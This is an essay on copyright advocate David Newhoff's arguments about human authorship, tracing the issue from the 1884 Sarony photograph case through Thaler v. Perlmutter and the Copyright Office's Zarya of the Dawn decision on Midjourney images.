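# David Newhoff on human authorship and copyright in AI-generated works

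## David Newhoff, the Sarony photograph and the rules of copyright

David Newhoff is an American writer and copyright advocate who runs the blog The Illusion of More. In *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?*, Newhoff (2020) told the story of an 1884 Supreme Court case over a portrait photograph, in which a printing company argued that a picture made by a machine could have no author. Generative AI, which produces images, text or music from a written prompt, has revived that argument. In *Generative AI's Analogs to Technological Disruptions of the Past*, a 2024 post on the blog, Newhoff holds that copyright should continue to protect only what a human has authored. However, a person who uses an image generator may sometimes meet that standard by directing the system until the picture expresses their own conception.

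Few people dispute the human authorship requirement. The Copyright Office, the US agency that examines and registers copyright claims, asked the public about AI and received more than 10,000 comments, roughly half of them on whether AI output can be copyrighted. According to the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the vast majority of commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI cannot be copyrighted. They disagreed about output to which a person had contributed something, which is where Newhoff's view is contentious.

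Newhoff is an advocate for artists, not a lawyer. After more than 20 years in corporate communications, he took up copyright in late 2011 through a consulting relationship with Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group in Washington. This was during the fight over SOPA and PIPA, two anti-piracy bills that opponents said would destroy the internet. In *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?*, a 2021 episode of the Atlanta library radio show Lost in the Stacks, he recalled that somebody had called him a copyright "maximalist" after two or three articles. He doesn't like the word, and says he starts from the law as it stands and asks where it is working. Still, he concedes that some people who make AI pictures may be authors, and adds in the 2024 post that this does not excuse companies that trained their systems on artists' work without permission.

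### The rules

Copyright in the United States rests on a clause of the Constitution that empowers Congress to give "authors" the exclusive right to their "writings" for limited times. Section 102(a) of the Copyright Act likewise protects only "original works of authorship". Copyright Law Casebook's *Constitutional Limits on the Scope of Copyright* (2014) explains that authorship is therefore both a statutory and a constitutional requirement. Congress has extended copyright to new kinds of works many times, but it cannot extend it to something that has no author.

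The test of authorship is originality. A work has to come from its author and show at least a "modicum" of creativity, but it does not have to be good.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In the radio interview, Newhoff gives the example of Shakespeare, who invented few of his own stories. If Shakespeare were writing *Romeo and Juliet* today, copyright would protect his words far more than the plot, and anyone else could still write a play about lovers from feuding families.

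Copyright law rejects the theory that effort alone earns protection, which lawyers call "sweat of the brow". According to The Illusion of More, labour neither creates a copyright nor makes one stronger. An amateur's lucky snapshot has copyright just as a painstaking studio portrait does.

Copyright arises when somebody fixes a work in a lasting form, such as on paper, film or a hard drive, even if a device does the fixing. RightsTech's *Picture This* (2023) observes that the device's role no longer makes anyone doubt that photographers are authors, even when they use digital cameras, which put more automation between the person and the stored picture. Registration is a separate step in which the Copyright Office records the owner's claim. Newhoff regards this step as administrative and would leave the courts to decide how much of a work the copyright covers.

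### "Oscar Wilde No. 18"

Oscar Wilde was 27 when he arrived in New York in January 1882 to lecture. The producer of Gilbert and Sullivan's operas had sent him because their new show, *Patience*, made fun of the aesthetic movement, and American audiences needed some idea of what that was. Wilde sat for Napoleon Sarony, the best-known celebrity photographer in the city. Sarony paid famous people for exclusive sittings and sold the pictures as collectible cards. A session with Sarah Bernhardt cost him $1,500, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Supremely Wilde*. He took 27 pictures of Wilde. In number 18, Wilde sits on a settee heaped with tapestries and fur, wearing a velvet suit, knee breeches and silk stockings, with his head resting on one hand and a small book in the other.

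A New York department store, Ehrich Bros., then used the portrait on cards advertising hats, which the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company had printed. *Sarony Photograph 18*, from Oscar Wilde in America, puts the Ehrich cards at 30,000 and says Burrow-Giles was about to deliver another 100,000 to a Chicago store, Mandel Bros., whose version Sarony's lawyers put before the court. Sarony sued Burrow-Giles, and the trial court counted 85,000 copies and awarded him $610.

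Burrow-Giles could not argue that the statute excluded photographs, because Congress had added them in 1865. The company instead argued that Congress had no power to add them, because a photograph was not a "writing" and had no "author". This was a serious argument, because five years earlier the Supreme Court had struck down a trademark law for going beyond the same clause. Justice Samuel Miller wrote that opinion and would also write this one. The trial judge had avoided the issue. The legal scholar Christine Haight Farley reports in *The Lingering Effects of Copyright’s Response to the Invention of Photography* (2004) that he ruled for Sarony only because the company had not overcome the presumption that acts of Congress are valid.

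The company's argument about the machine was better than its reputation. The company granted that photography involved invention, but credited it to whoever devised the chemicals, plates and apparatus, all of which could be patented. The photographer, it argued, only did the manual work of transferring the appearance of an existing object to a plate, and the great merit of the result was its accuracy. On this account, a camera operator, unlike an engraver or painter, has no conception of his own to put into the picture.

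### What the Court decided

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, Miller first considered the meaning of "writings". The first Congress gave copyright to maps and charts in 1790, listing them ahead of books, and Congress added prints in 1802. Miller thought this reading of the clause "almost conclusive" because many of the men behind those laws had helped to frame the Constitution and nobody had disputed the resulting rights in nearly a century. He concluded that writings include every form by which "the ideas in the mind of the author are given visible expression", and that photographs were probably missing from the 1802 list only because photography did not exist yet. For "author", he used a dictionary definition, "he to whom anything owes its origin; originator; maker".

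Miller never quite answered the argument about the machine. The company's description, he wrote, "may be true in regard to the ordinary production of a photograph", and on that question "we decide nothing". *Reconciling copyright originality for photography and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) remarks that it may surprise modern lawyers that the Court took the point so seriously. Miller instead asked for proof of originality. An inventor has to satisfy an examiner before getting a patent, whereas in 1884 a claimant secured copyright by depositing two copies of the work with the Librarian of Congress, along with a name and a title page. Since no official had checked the work for originality, the owner had to prove it when he sued.

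The trial court had found that Sarony made the picture "entirely from his own original mental conception, to which he gave visible form". He posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume, draperies and other accessories, set the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted. On those facts, the justices declared the portrait an original work of art and Sarony its author.

Miller found support in an English decision of 1883, *Nottage v. Jackson*, about a group photograph of the Australian cricket team. The owners of a London studio had sent an employee to take it and then registered themselves as the authors. They lost, because the English judges thought the author was the person who came nearest to being "the cause of the picture", the one who put the sitters in position. (American law would now probably call the photograph a work made for hire and treat the employer as the author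 of what an employee makes on the job.)

Sarony's regular operator, Benjamin Richardson, worked the camera, and Farley finds no evidence that Sarony gave him any technical direction. Nobody claimed that Richardson was the author, so the Court did not have to compare the two men. Still, everything the Court credited to Sarony happened in front of the lens, before the exposure. Miller did not mention framing, timing or retouching, though Sarony was a skilled retoucher. Nor did he mention choosing the best shots, though Sarony registered only 11 of the 27.

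Farley's explanation is that courts were by then accepting photographs as evidence on the theory that no one had shaped them. A Georgia court wrote in 1882 that it could not imagine a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". If authorship lay in arranging the scene, courts could grant copyright in a photograph and still treat what the camera produced as an accurate record. This is plausible, though it is an inference about motive. Farley also supplies most of a simpler explanation: the list of choices appears in Sarony's own brief, which left out retouching and camera work.

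The list may also credit Sarony with some things that belonged to Wilde, who managed his public image carefully and whose head-on-hand pose was something of a trademark. In December 1883, while the case was before the Court, the *New York Times* ran a joking piece headlined "Did Sarony Invent Oscar Wilde?", which Ginsburg (2020) reprints in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (US 1884)*. Newhoff took his book's title from it. In the Lost in the Stacks interview he grants that Sarony did not invent Wilde and calls the point "not legally germane". That is right about Wilde himself but less convincing about the photograph, because the Court named pose and expression among the things that made Sarony its author.

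### Ordinary photographs and the charge of circularity

Miller's reservation about "ordinary" photographs never became a rule against them. As Farley points out, his reasoning, read literally, would seem to exclude casual snapshots and perhaps standardised studio portraits. Later judges mostly found an author anyway, often by repeating Sarony's list for pictures it did not fit. In an 1891 case about a portrait of a mother and child, the court noted that the child had put a finger in her mouth without any direction from the photographer. It conceded that he had done less than Sarony but upheld the copyright. By 1916 a New York court had protected a photograph of a building, which a photographer cannot pose, on the basis of light, shade and position.

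Newhoff traces today's low threshold of originality to this history, though he does not claim that the Sarony case affected everything. Artists and critics had argued since 1839 over whether the camera merely records facts. He argues that the lawsuit forced the law to take up the same question and identify what the human had added, because for the first time a machine was plainly doing much of the work alongside a human author. Photographers do not make the landscapes they photograph, he said on Lost in the Stacks, but the law has come to recognise their choices in the picture, which can be very subtle, as a kind of authorship. The 2024 post goes on to discuss Justice Holmes in 1903 and Judge Learned Hand in 1921, who found protectable expression in the "personality" of the artist. Newhoff also wonders there how the case would have gone if Sarony had sued over one of the plainer portraits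 of the period.

In *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?*, Newhoff also acknowledges the main objection to the doctrine. Citing Jane Gaines, whose *Contested Culture* (1991) discusses the Wilde photograph, he reports the criticism that copyright rests on a "convenient fiction". The law protects original works made by authors, and authors, in turn, are the people who make original works.

The charge of circularity holds for the definitions. An author is the person to whom a work owes its origin, an original work is one that originates with its author, and a judge can't learn from either one what to look for. The charge is weaker against the case itself. The trial court found that "author" in photography meant "the person who so produced the photograph", where "so" referred to the posing, the draperies and the light. Those were facts the company could have contested. The reasoning becomes circular later,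 once courts stop asking for such facts and presume that whoever stood behind the camera must have chosen something.

Newhoff accepts a surprising amount of this, given that he wrote a book in defence of copyright. "Inference is not evidence of authorship," he writes on The Illusion of More, and he thinks the justices had an easy job because Sarony's contribution was visible throughout the picture. In his view, the presumption did little harm until the last few years, when people first had reason to wonder whether large amounts of apparently creative work had authors. The problem is a little older than that. In 2004 Farley pointed to surveillance cameras and satellites, whose pictures are hard to classify as authored or unauthored under the Sarony doctrine.

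## Thaler v. Perlmutter and the case against machine authors

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the "Creativity Machine". On 19 May 2019, he applied to the Copyright Office to register a picture it had made, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named the machine as the author, described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine", and claimed the copyright for himself because he owned the machine. Newhoff is willing to treat some users of image generators as authors, but he thinks Thaler's claim had to fail.

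The Copyright Office refused Thaler's application three times, in August 2019, March 2020 and February 2022. (Newhoff dates the application to 2022, but that was the year of the last refusal.) In a decision quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the Office's Review Board told Thaler that he had to show a human author or persuade the Office "to depart from a century of copyright jurisprudence".

Thaler sued and lost at every stage. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided on 18 August 2023, Judge Beryl Howell of the United States District Court for the District of Columbia called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). That left the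 appeals ruling in place, but the justices can still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

### What the appeals court decided

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Patricia Millett (2025) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Copyright Act covers only works "authored in the first instance by a human being". The ruling interprets a statute, which Congress can amend. The Copyright Office had also argued that the Constitution requires a human author, which would put the rule out of Congress's reach, but Millett saw no need to decide that question.

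She also did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author because he had made and used the machine. He first raised this argument in the district court, where he said that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". Howell refused to consider it because Thaler had repeatedly told the Office the opposite, and a court reviewing an agency's decision has to work from the facts the agency had. On appeal he gave the argument one sentence, and Millett held that he had waived it. The waiver may not have hurt any claim based on prompting much, since Thaler had neither prompted the system nor altered the picture, according to what he told an article on Mondaq. It is still undecided whether someone who builds an autonomous system is the author of what it makes.

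Newhoff argued his own case in *The Human Condition is Inherent to Copyright Law*, a post he wrote for The Illusion of More in 2024, the week after the appeal hearing. He and the judges agree about the result, but their reasoning sometimes differs.

### Incentives

Newhoff starts with the purpose of copyright, which in his view is to give authors an incentive to produce and distribute their work. A machine does not need an incentive. He thinks Thaler's reasoning implies instead that copyright exists to get "creative" works manufactured by any means. If anyone deserves a reward for inventing a machine that makes pictures, he thinks it should come from patent law.

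The judges said much the same about machines. "Non-human actors need no incentivization with the promise of exclusive rights", Howell wrote. Millett added that Thaler had not explained how the rule would lead to less original work, since the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives.

This is an incomplete answer to Thaler. He was worried about the people who build and operate AI systems, and they do respond to incentives. The law protects photographs even though cameras don't respond to incentives. Newhoff's point about patents covers the inventor but not a company that pays to run the system and bring its output to the public. Millett's better reply is that people can still get copyright in works they make with the help of AI. The rule withholds protection only where no human author contributed. She said that if the rule did lead to fewer original works, Congress would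 have to weigh that loss.

Millett was also more cautious than Newhoff. She accepted that people might one day build machines that respond to incentives, and mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry" but has an intelligence comparable to a human's. In her view, Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with such machines when they arrived. Newhoff made no such allowance when a reader argued with him in the comments under his post on The Illusion of More. He replied that only humans have standing in court, "Full stop." He would presumably exclude Data too, in which case his argument can't rest on incentives alone.

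### The word "author"

The Copyright Act does not define "author", and Thaler accused the Copyright Office of inventing the requirement that an author be human. Newhoff replies that it would be absurd for the Act to specify this. Laws often refer to "voters", "employees" and "victims" without specifying that these are humans, and nobody infers that cats or machines might qualify. He thinks the Office spelled out its rule because people were always liable to submit attractive things they had not created. The Office's manual gives the example of driftwood shaped by the sea.

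The Office's lawyers argued similarly, at least about employment. "Employees are human", they wrote in a brief that Morgan Lewis' *Dueling Briefs Filed Over Human Authorship Requirement for US Copyright Registration* (2024) describes. But common sense about the word "author" doesn't settle the matter. It is a harder word than "voter" because the Copyright Act lets a corporation count as an author, whereas no corporation can vote.

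Thaler had offered a 2023 dictionary definition of an author as "one that originates or creates something", close to the definition the Supreme Court used in *Burrow-Giles*. Millett instead considered whether the rest of the Copyright Act would make sense if an author could be a machine. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine can't own anything. The term normally runs for the author's life plus 70 years. Some rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. An owner who transfers a copyright has to sign for it, and joint authors have to intend to merge their contributions. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that have owners and need repairs.

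She did not claim that every author must have all these attributes. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote copyrighted books when the law did not let them own the copyrights. She based her conclusion on the Act as a whole, which makes it harder to answer than Newhoff's analogy because Thaler would have to explain away many provisions, not just one undefined word.

The history supports Newhoff's claim that the Copyright Office did not invent the rule in response to AI. The head of the Office raised the question of computers and authorship in a 1966 report to Congress, and in 1973 the Office wrote into its manual that a work must owe its origin to "a human agent". Millett inferred that Congress had adopted this understanding when it passed the current Act three years later.

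She also relied on a commission that Congress created in 1974 to study copyright and new technology. In its 1978 final report, the commission called the computer an "inert instrument" that does only what it is directed to do. That is good evidence of what Congress would have meant by "author" in 1976, the question before her. It is weaker evidence that anybody had considered a machine like Thaler's and decided that it could not be an author, because the commission didn't think a computer could make pictures without direction.

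In a later post on The Illusion of More, Newhoff adds the "monkey selfie" case, in which an animal rights group sued on behalf of a macaque that had photographed itself. The court dismissed the claim because animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act. Newhoff is right that rules about who holds rights extend well beyond copyright, but the case is a weak argument against Thaler, who is human and wanted the rights for himself.

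Finally, Thaler told the Supreme Court that the human authorship rule, if "consistently enforced", would end protection for many photographs, according to IPWatchdog's *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too* (2025). That might be true of footage from an unattended security camera, but it exaggerates the effect on most other pictures, since the appeals court required only that the author be a person and expressly allowed that person to use AI.

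### Work made for hire

Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, because the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, and that the law should therefore treat him as the picture's author.

Newhoff answers that work made for hire moves rights from an author to a business. The rights arise in the human employee when she fixes the work, and her employment contract passes them on, perhaps in advance. No rights arise in a machine, so it has none to pass on. He thinks owning the machine makes the comparison with employment worse, because employers don't own their employees. One judge had asked at the hearing whether slave owners ever held copyright in the work of people they enslaved, a comparison Newhoff calls "as ugly as it is unfounded". He says that slavery robbed human beings of their agency, while an AI system has none to lose and is no more a slave or an employee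 than Thaler's coffee maker.

"Transfer" describes an ordinary sale of copyright better than it describes the work-made-for-hire doctrine. Under section 201(b) of the Copyright Act, the employer "is considered the author" and owns all the rights unless the parties agree otherwise in a signed document, so an employee doesn't need to sign anything over. Copyright in a work made for hire lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, regardless of anyone's lifespan. An author who sells a copyright can usually reclaim it after 35 years, but an employee has no such right. Newhoff states that an author has to convey her rights in writing, even to a business she owns outright. That is correct for sales but wrong for works she makes as that business's employee.

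The appeals court's reading of section 201(b) is close to Newhoff's account. Millett emphasized that Congress said the employer is "considered" the author, not that the employer is the author. On her reading, a human creates the work, and then the copyright and the status of author "transfer instantaneously, as a matter of law" to whoever hired that person. Unlike in Newhoff's account, the transfer happens by statute and needs no contract. Matt Blaszczyk, a research fellow at the University of Michigan Law School, objects that the Act never mentions an author "in the first instance" and that the court invented the idea to reconcile human authorship with corporate authors.

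His objection has some force, because "considered" shows only that the employer's authorship is a legal fiction, not who must actually have created the work. Millett based the human-author requirement on another part of the Act, the phrase "works of authorship", which covers works made for hire like any others.

A simpler answer does not depend on any transfer. A work made for hire needs either an employee or, for certain kinds of commissioned work, a written agreement signed by both sides. Howell noted in a footnote that a machine can be neither an employee nor a party to a contract, and the Justice Department told the Supreme Court the same in January 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Urges Supreme Court to Deny Cert in Thaler’s Latest Bid* (2026). Newhoff's conclusion is sound on that basis, although his description of the doctrine is not quite right.

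### The farmer's apple

Thaler also argued from ordinary property law that the owner of a machine should own what it produces, just as a farmer who owns an orchard owns the apples.

Newhoff agrees, up to a point, and this is probably his most useful argument for a reader who finds the result unfair. Thaler can print "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and sell the prints, because he owns them. But owning an object doesn't mean owning the copyright in what it shows. Somebody who buys a painting doesn't usually get the right to reproduce it, and a rare first edition can be worth a fortune long after the copyright in the text has expired. On The Illusion of More, he imagines a mutant apple whose skin displays a picture of the orchard where it grew. The farmer can sell the apple, put the picture on T-shirts, use it as a trademark and even found a "Cult of the Miraculous Apple". But he has no copyright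 in the picture, so his neighbours can print it on T-shirts too, provided they don't infringe his trademark.

Howell reasoned that the rules for passing on property don't apply "where no property right exists to transfer in the first instance".

The apple story refutes the claim that copyright automatically follows ownership. It is weaker evidence that the machine's picture has no author, since the farmer did nothing to get a picture and Thaler built his machine to produce them. *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, which Howell cites, is a closer match. An appeals court refused copyright in a garden, although a person had planned the planting, because the garden owed its form to the forces of nature. So designing the conditions in which something will grow doesn't necessarily make anyone its author.

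### Mass output and the British exception

Newhoff next argues that if Thaler had won, a handful of companies could set their systems to generate millions of works, few of which would be worth anything. He also expects the copyrights would be unenforceable, because the tests courts apply would fail when one AI was accused of infringing another's rights. He doesn't name the tests, but proof of copying is an obvious candidate. A claimant has to show that the defendant copied the work rather than arriving at something similar independently, and two systems trained on much the same material might produce similar pictures without either copying the other.

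The courts did not need this argument, and it fits poorly with what Newhoff wrote soon afterwards. In his next post about AI authorship on The Illusion of More, he predicts that people will try to automate copyright claims over huge volumes of AI material and sue for damages. His example is Michael Smith, who faced criminal charges for collecting royalties by flooding streaming services with AI-generated music. If nobody could enforce these rights, there would be little point in automating claims to them. The more plausible danger is that claimants could enforce the rights often enough to make suing worthwhile, against people who would rather pay than fight a lawsuit. Newhoff could warn of that danger without claiming that the rights would be worthless.

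Newhoff's boldest claim is that abandoning human authorship would "render copyright (and possibly other laws) meaningless". British experience suggests otherwise. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988 gave 50 years of copyright to computer-generated works with no human author, and it named as the author whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating them. The rest of British copyright law carried on as before. This is only a weak test of his prediction, because for most of the following decades hardly any computer could produce such a work, and in December 2024 the British government asked the public whether to abolish the protection. The flood he describes is a reason to think the exception unwise, but the British law shows that a legislature can make one without making copyright meaningless.

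### Is human authorship only rhetoric?

Blaszczyk also attacks the human authorship rule, but unlike Thaler, he does not want copyright for machines. His 2025 draft, *Posthuman Copyright*, calls human authorship "an ideology to which the law is only nominally faithful". He argues that copyright has favoured powerful corporations over authors for more than a century. In his view, the Copyright Office and the courts talk about human creativity to restore the legitimacy of copyright, which has lost public support. He argues that the rule requires too little human input to protect artists from AI. In a passage that Newhoff quotes, he says the law should turn its attention, and the money, to "human, rather than corporate authors".

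Part of his case concerns incentives. He draws on Ryan Abbott, the lawyer for both Thaler and Jason Allen, an artist suing separately over an AI-generated image. Abbott argued that copyright exists for corporations that invest in creative work, not to motivate writers like J.K. Rowling. Blaszczyk agrees that copyright works this way but dislikes the consequences.

Newhoff responded on The Illusion of More in *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk*. He thinks that whether copyright makes artists create is the wrong question. Many artists would say that they create because they can't help it, but also that they want to earn a living and don't want anybody exploiting their work without permission or payment. In his experience, the real obstacles for independent artists are not understanding copyright and failing to register their work.

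This account of artists is more believable than the one in his argument against Thaler, and it somewhat weakens that argument. If artists would create anyway, copyright's incentive lies mostly in letting them earn a living from their work and control its use. A machine still has no claim, since it has no living to earn, but "copyright causes people to create" becomes too simple a premise for either side.

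Newhoff says that Blaszczyk never explains how Disney's copyright portfolio changes the law for an independent illustrator. He lists seven recent disputes in which independent creators enforced their rights, mostly against wealthier companies, including the photographer Lynn Goldsmith's case against the Andy Warhol Foundation. His best example is his friend Bill Westwood, who has been a medical illustrator for more than 60 years and has enforced his copyrights about twenty times, most recently in a settlement with a large publisher. Such cases rarely make the news, and many claims settle before anyone files a complaint. Newhoff says that academics who think copyright no longer serves human creators should at least estimate how many creators like Westwood there are.

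That demand is fair, but nobody in this exchange meets it. Newhoff admits that his list is anecdotal. It proves that individuals can use the system, sometimes successfully against much larger opponents. Blaszczyk's complaint is about who benefits most, and a corporation could take nearly all the money in a system that Westwood still found worth using.

Newhoff says less about the other half of the argument, that the human authorship rule requires very little. Thaler lost because he insisted that no human had taken part. A company that wants copyright in machine output has no reason to say that, and could name the employee who typed the prompt as the author. The appeals court did not say how much that employee would have to do. Newhoff expects people to take advantage, and wrote on The Illusion of More in 2024 that "parties will lie."

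## Zarya of the Dawn and the comparison between a camera and an image generator

The artist Kris Kashtanova claimed to have made pictures with a machine's help, a more common claim than Stephen Thaler's, which was that no human had made his picture. Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and produced its pictures with Midjourney, a program that generates images from text prompts. The Copyright Office registered the comic in September 2022. The application had not mentioned Midjourney, and officials moved to cancel the registration after learning of its use from Kashtanova's social media posts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*, Kashtanova said they had been "open" with the Office about how they made the book, but the Office disagreed.

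Robert Kasunic, an associate register of copyrights, gave the decision in a letter of 21 February 2023, which The Fashion Law quotes at length. He replaced the registration with a narrower one. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text, which they had written without AI, and in the selection of the pictures and the arrangement of pictures and words on each page. But the new registration excluded the individual images. Kashtanova could therefore stop somebody from reprinting the comic, but probably not from putting a single picture of Zarya on a poster.

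Kasunic had a precedent for dividing a book this way. A federal appeals court had held that a book whose words supposedly came from "non-human spiritual beings" could have copyright only if humans had selected and arranged the revelations.

### Who was the "master mind"?

Midjourney generated four pictures from each initial prompt. Kashtanova picked one or more of them, changed the prompt or other inputs, and generated new pictures. Kashtanova said they had entered "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" until the image was as close as possible to what they had imagined.

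Kasunic relied on the Sarony case. Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) quotes him as writing that a person who prompts Midjourney does not "actually form" the images and is not the "master mind" behind them. His main reason was that users can't predict what Midjourney will produce. One of Kashtanova's prompts asked for "dark skin hands holding an old photograph". According to Tech Policy Press' *Potential Implications of US Copyright Office Determination on AI Generated Work*, Kashtanova had no control over the exact colour and shape of the hands, how the hands held the photograph or what it showed. Kasunic found a "significant distance" between the prompts and the pictures, and compared Kashtanova to a client giving general directions to a hired artist. He thought editing software was different because the artist decides what to alter and takes specific steps to alter it. He treated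 the time Kashtanova had spent as "sweat of the brow", which does not qualify a work for copyright.

Both phrases he borrowed come from *Nottage v. Jackson*, the English case about the cricketers' photograph, which Justice Miller had quoted in *Burrow-Giles*. There, the person who "actually formed the picture" did so "by putting the persons in position", not by working the camera. The phrases are therefore weak grounds for rejecting the claim of Kashtanova, who also claimed credit for the arrangement and left the mechanical part to the image generator. The Office's better point is that the photographer in London could see each cricketer and move him, while Kashtanova could only ask for hands and see what the generator produced.

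Kashtanova had retouched Zarya's mouth in one picture, but Kasunic found the changes too slight for copyright protection. In another picture, Kashtanova had used Photoshop to age a face, smooth gradients and alter lines. Kasunic could not tell which parts of that picture came from Photoshop and which from Midjourney, but he accepted that copyright could cover any substantive edits.

### Lindberg's reply

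Van Lindberg, one of Kashtanova's lawyers, objected in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) that the Office had used the wrong legal standard. He argued that an author needs to contribute only a "modicum of creativity" and does not have to foresee the result. Jackson Pollock could not predict how his paint would drip, and some famous photographs captured people or animals by mistake. Lindberg also denied that Midjourney's output was random. He said that the prompt "cute purple dinosaur" produces a cute purple dinosaur, and that artists gain more control by adding detail. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Comic Art Dispute Leaves Copyright Protections Open-Ended*, he said that Kashtanova had directed "the lighting, the content, the setting, the scenery, the feel". In his view, it should not matter whether a computer generated these things or a camera captured them.

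Lindberg is right that authors don't have to predict their results. If they did, Pollock could not have owned the copyright in his drip paintings. But the modicum test only measures how creative a person's contribution is. It can't settle whether Kashtanova had made the contribution, which was the point in dispute. The dinosaur example doesn't settle that either, because "cute purple dinosaur" is an idea that anyone may use. The expression lies in details such as the shape of the head, the pose and the shade of purple, which the words don't determine. Pollock, by contrast, produced every drip by moving his arm, even the drips he did not plan.

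In March 2023, Kashtanova applied to register another picture, "Rose Enigma", and responded to the charge that the system's output was random. Their lawyers wrote that anybody who gave the same models the same text and image would get the same result, as Law360 (2023) reported. That shows the system is consistent, but it doesn't show that Kashtanova decided what it would draw. Someone who winds a music box gets the same tune every time without having written it. The stronger part of the application was that Kashtanova had given the system an image as well as words.

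### Two mermaids and a walrus

Newhoff addressed the comparison with photography in his autumn 2024 post, *Generative AI's Analogs to Technological Disruptions of the Past*. The post discusses Midjourney but never mentions *Zarya*, so readers can only infer what it implies for Kashtanova's images.

Newhoff writes on The Illusion of More that if you tell a camera to make an image of "two mermaids and a walrus", it "will do nothing whatsoever". Somebody has to put mermaids and a walrus, or people dressed as them, in front of the lens. If you type the same words into Midjourney, you get several finished pictures. You supplied only the idea, and the system supplied everything that distinguishes one picture of two mermaids and a walrus from another, such as the poses, the light and the size of the walrus. Newhoff calls the output a "probability outcome", roughly the system's estimate of what such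 a picture would look like, and says the form it takes is "a crapshoot". He thinks the user is no more its author than if they had described the idea to a human artist.

Newhoff and the Copyright Office agree up to this point. The request for hands holding an old photograph is much like the request for mermaids, so by his reasoning Kashtanova did not author the first images the generator produced.

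Newhoff imagines a user who goes on to enter "more complex and nuanced prompts" until the image looks like what she has in mind. He compares her to a studio photographer who takes a few test shots of the subject against a simple backdrop, then changes the pose, lighting, make-up, wardrobe and props until the idea becomes a distinctive expression. Kashtanova described a very similar process. If Kashtanova's account is accurate, Newhoff's reasoning supports a copyright claim to at least some of the images. Kasunic rejected that possibility when he wrote that users lack comparable control over the initial image "or any final image".

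The comparison with the studio is weakened by the fact that a photographer can move a lamp without changing the chair or the sitter, while a Midjourney user who changed one word of a prompt might get a different chair. Users may be working towards a picture they have imagined, or they may be generating new batches until they see one they like. A reader with experience of AI art commented under Lindberg's article that the process felt like a Google image search, in which "you just settle" for the nearest option. The Office sees Jason Allen's 624 prompts in much the same way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Allen asked for an array of images and "selected his favorite among the results".

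Newhoff's phrase about what the user "has in mind" suggests that directing an image generator differs from choosing among its outputs in that the user has already conceived of the image. A saved series of prompts might even be better evidence of that conception than Sarony had of his, since nobody wrote down what he said to Wilde.

### The test shots

Newhoff concedes that photographers and AI users are in different positions at the start. Copyright protects the photographer's first test shots, even if they are only steps towards the picture she wants, but not the AI user's first images of mermaids. He calls this difference "vexing" and says the photographer's effort can't explain it, since a test shot can take a fraction of a second.

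Newhoff never quite says what explains it, but his mermaid example suggests an answer. A photographer taking a test shot chooses its viewpoint, framing and moment, perhaps carelessly, because the camera can't. The first picture of the mermaids also has a viewpoint and a framing, but the user didn't choose them.

A photographer has copyright in every frame, but under Newhoff's approach, protection for a series of generated pictures would have to begin somewhere between the first mermaids and the last, and he gives no rule for finding that point. It is also unclear how much the copyright would cover, since the last picture might still contain a walrus that the user never altered. The copyright scholar James Grimmelmann told Understanding AI in 2023 that the Office's position follows fairly logically from existing doctrine but "seems like a quagmire". Newhoff's more generous approach could be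 even harder to apply, because somebody would have to examine the history of each picture.

### The Sarony Paradox

Newhoff uses the heading "The Sarony Paradox" for the problem that an image's careful composition no longer proves it had an author. In 1884, a judge who saw the photograph of Wilde among the draperies could safely infer that somebody had posed him. An image generator can now produce the same signs of deliberate choice when nobody has made those choices. Newhoff gives the example of a "19th century cabinet card", the kind of collectible Sarony sold, which is neither a work of authorship nor a relic of the period because a computer generated it last month.

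Newhoff does not want the Copyright Office to ask for proof of authorship, though somebody could ask for it again, as the courts did in Sarony's case. In late 2023, in the Warfare of Art & Law Podcast episode *Copyright Advocate & Author David Newhoff on State Sovereign Immunity, IP, AI*, he said that the Office had never before asked how an applicant made a work, whether with markers, crayons or a camera. He understood why it had started asking, since officials did not want to register thousands of works that no human had authored. He suggested that the Office add a simple question about whether AI had contributed and leave the rest to the courts if a dispute arose.

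The registration for Newhoff's own book disclaims the photographs he didn't take, which is easy to do when somebody else made the whole photograph. He doubted that a disclaimer works as well for a single picture that a human and a machine both contributed to. Under his approach, Kashtanova's images could have stayed in the registration, with a note that AI had contributed, until Kashtanova sued somebody for copying one.

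This would work well enough with honest applicants, and Newhoff acknowledged that the answer would partly depend on their integrity. But it would put people accused of copying at a disadvantage. If the owner registers a work within five years of publishing it, a court treats the registration certificate as initial evidence that the copyright is valid. The defendant would first have to cast doubt on the picture's authorship, when only the plaintiff knew how it was made.

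### Personality

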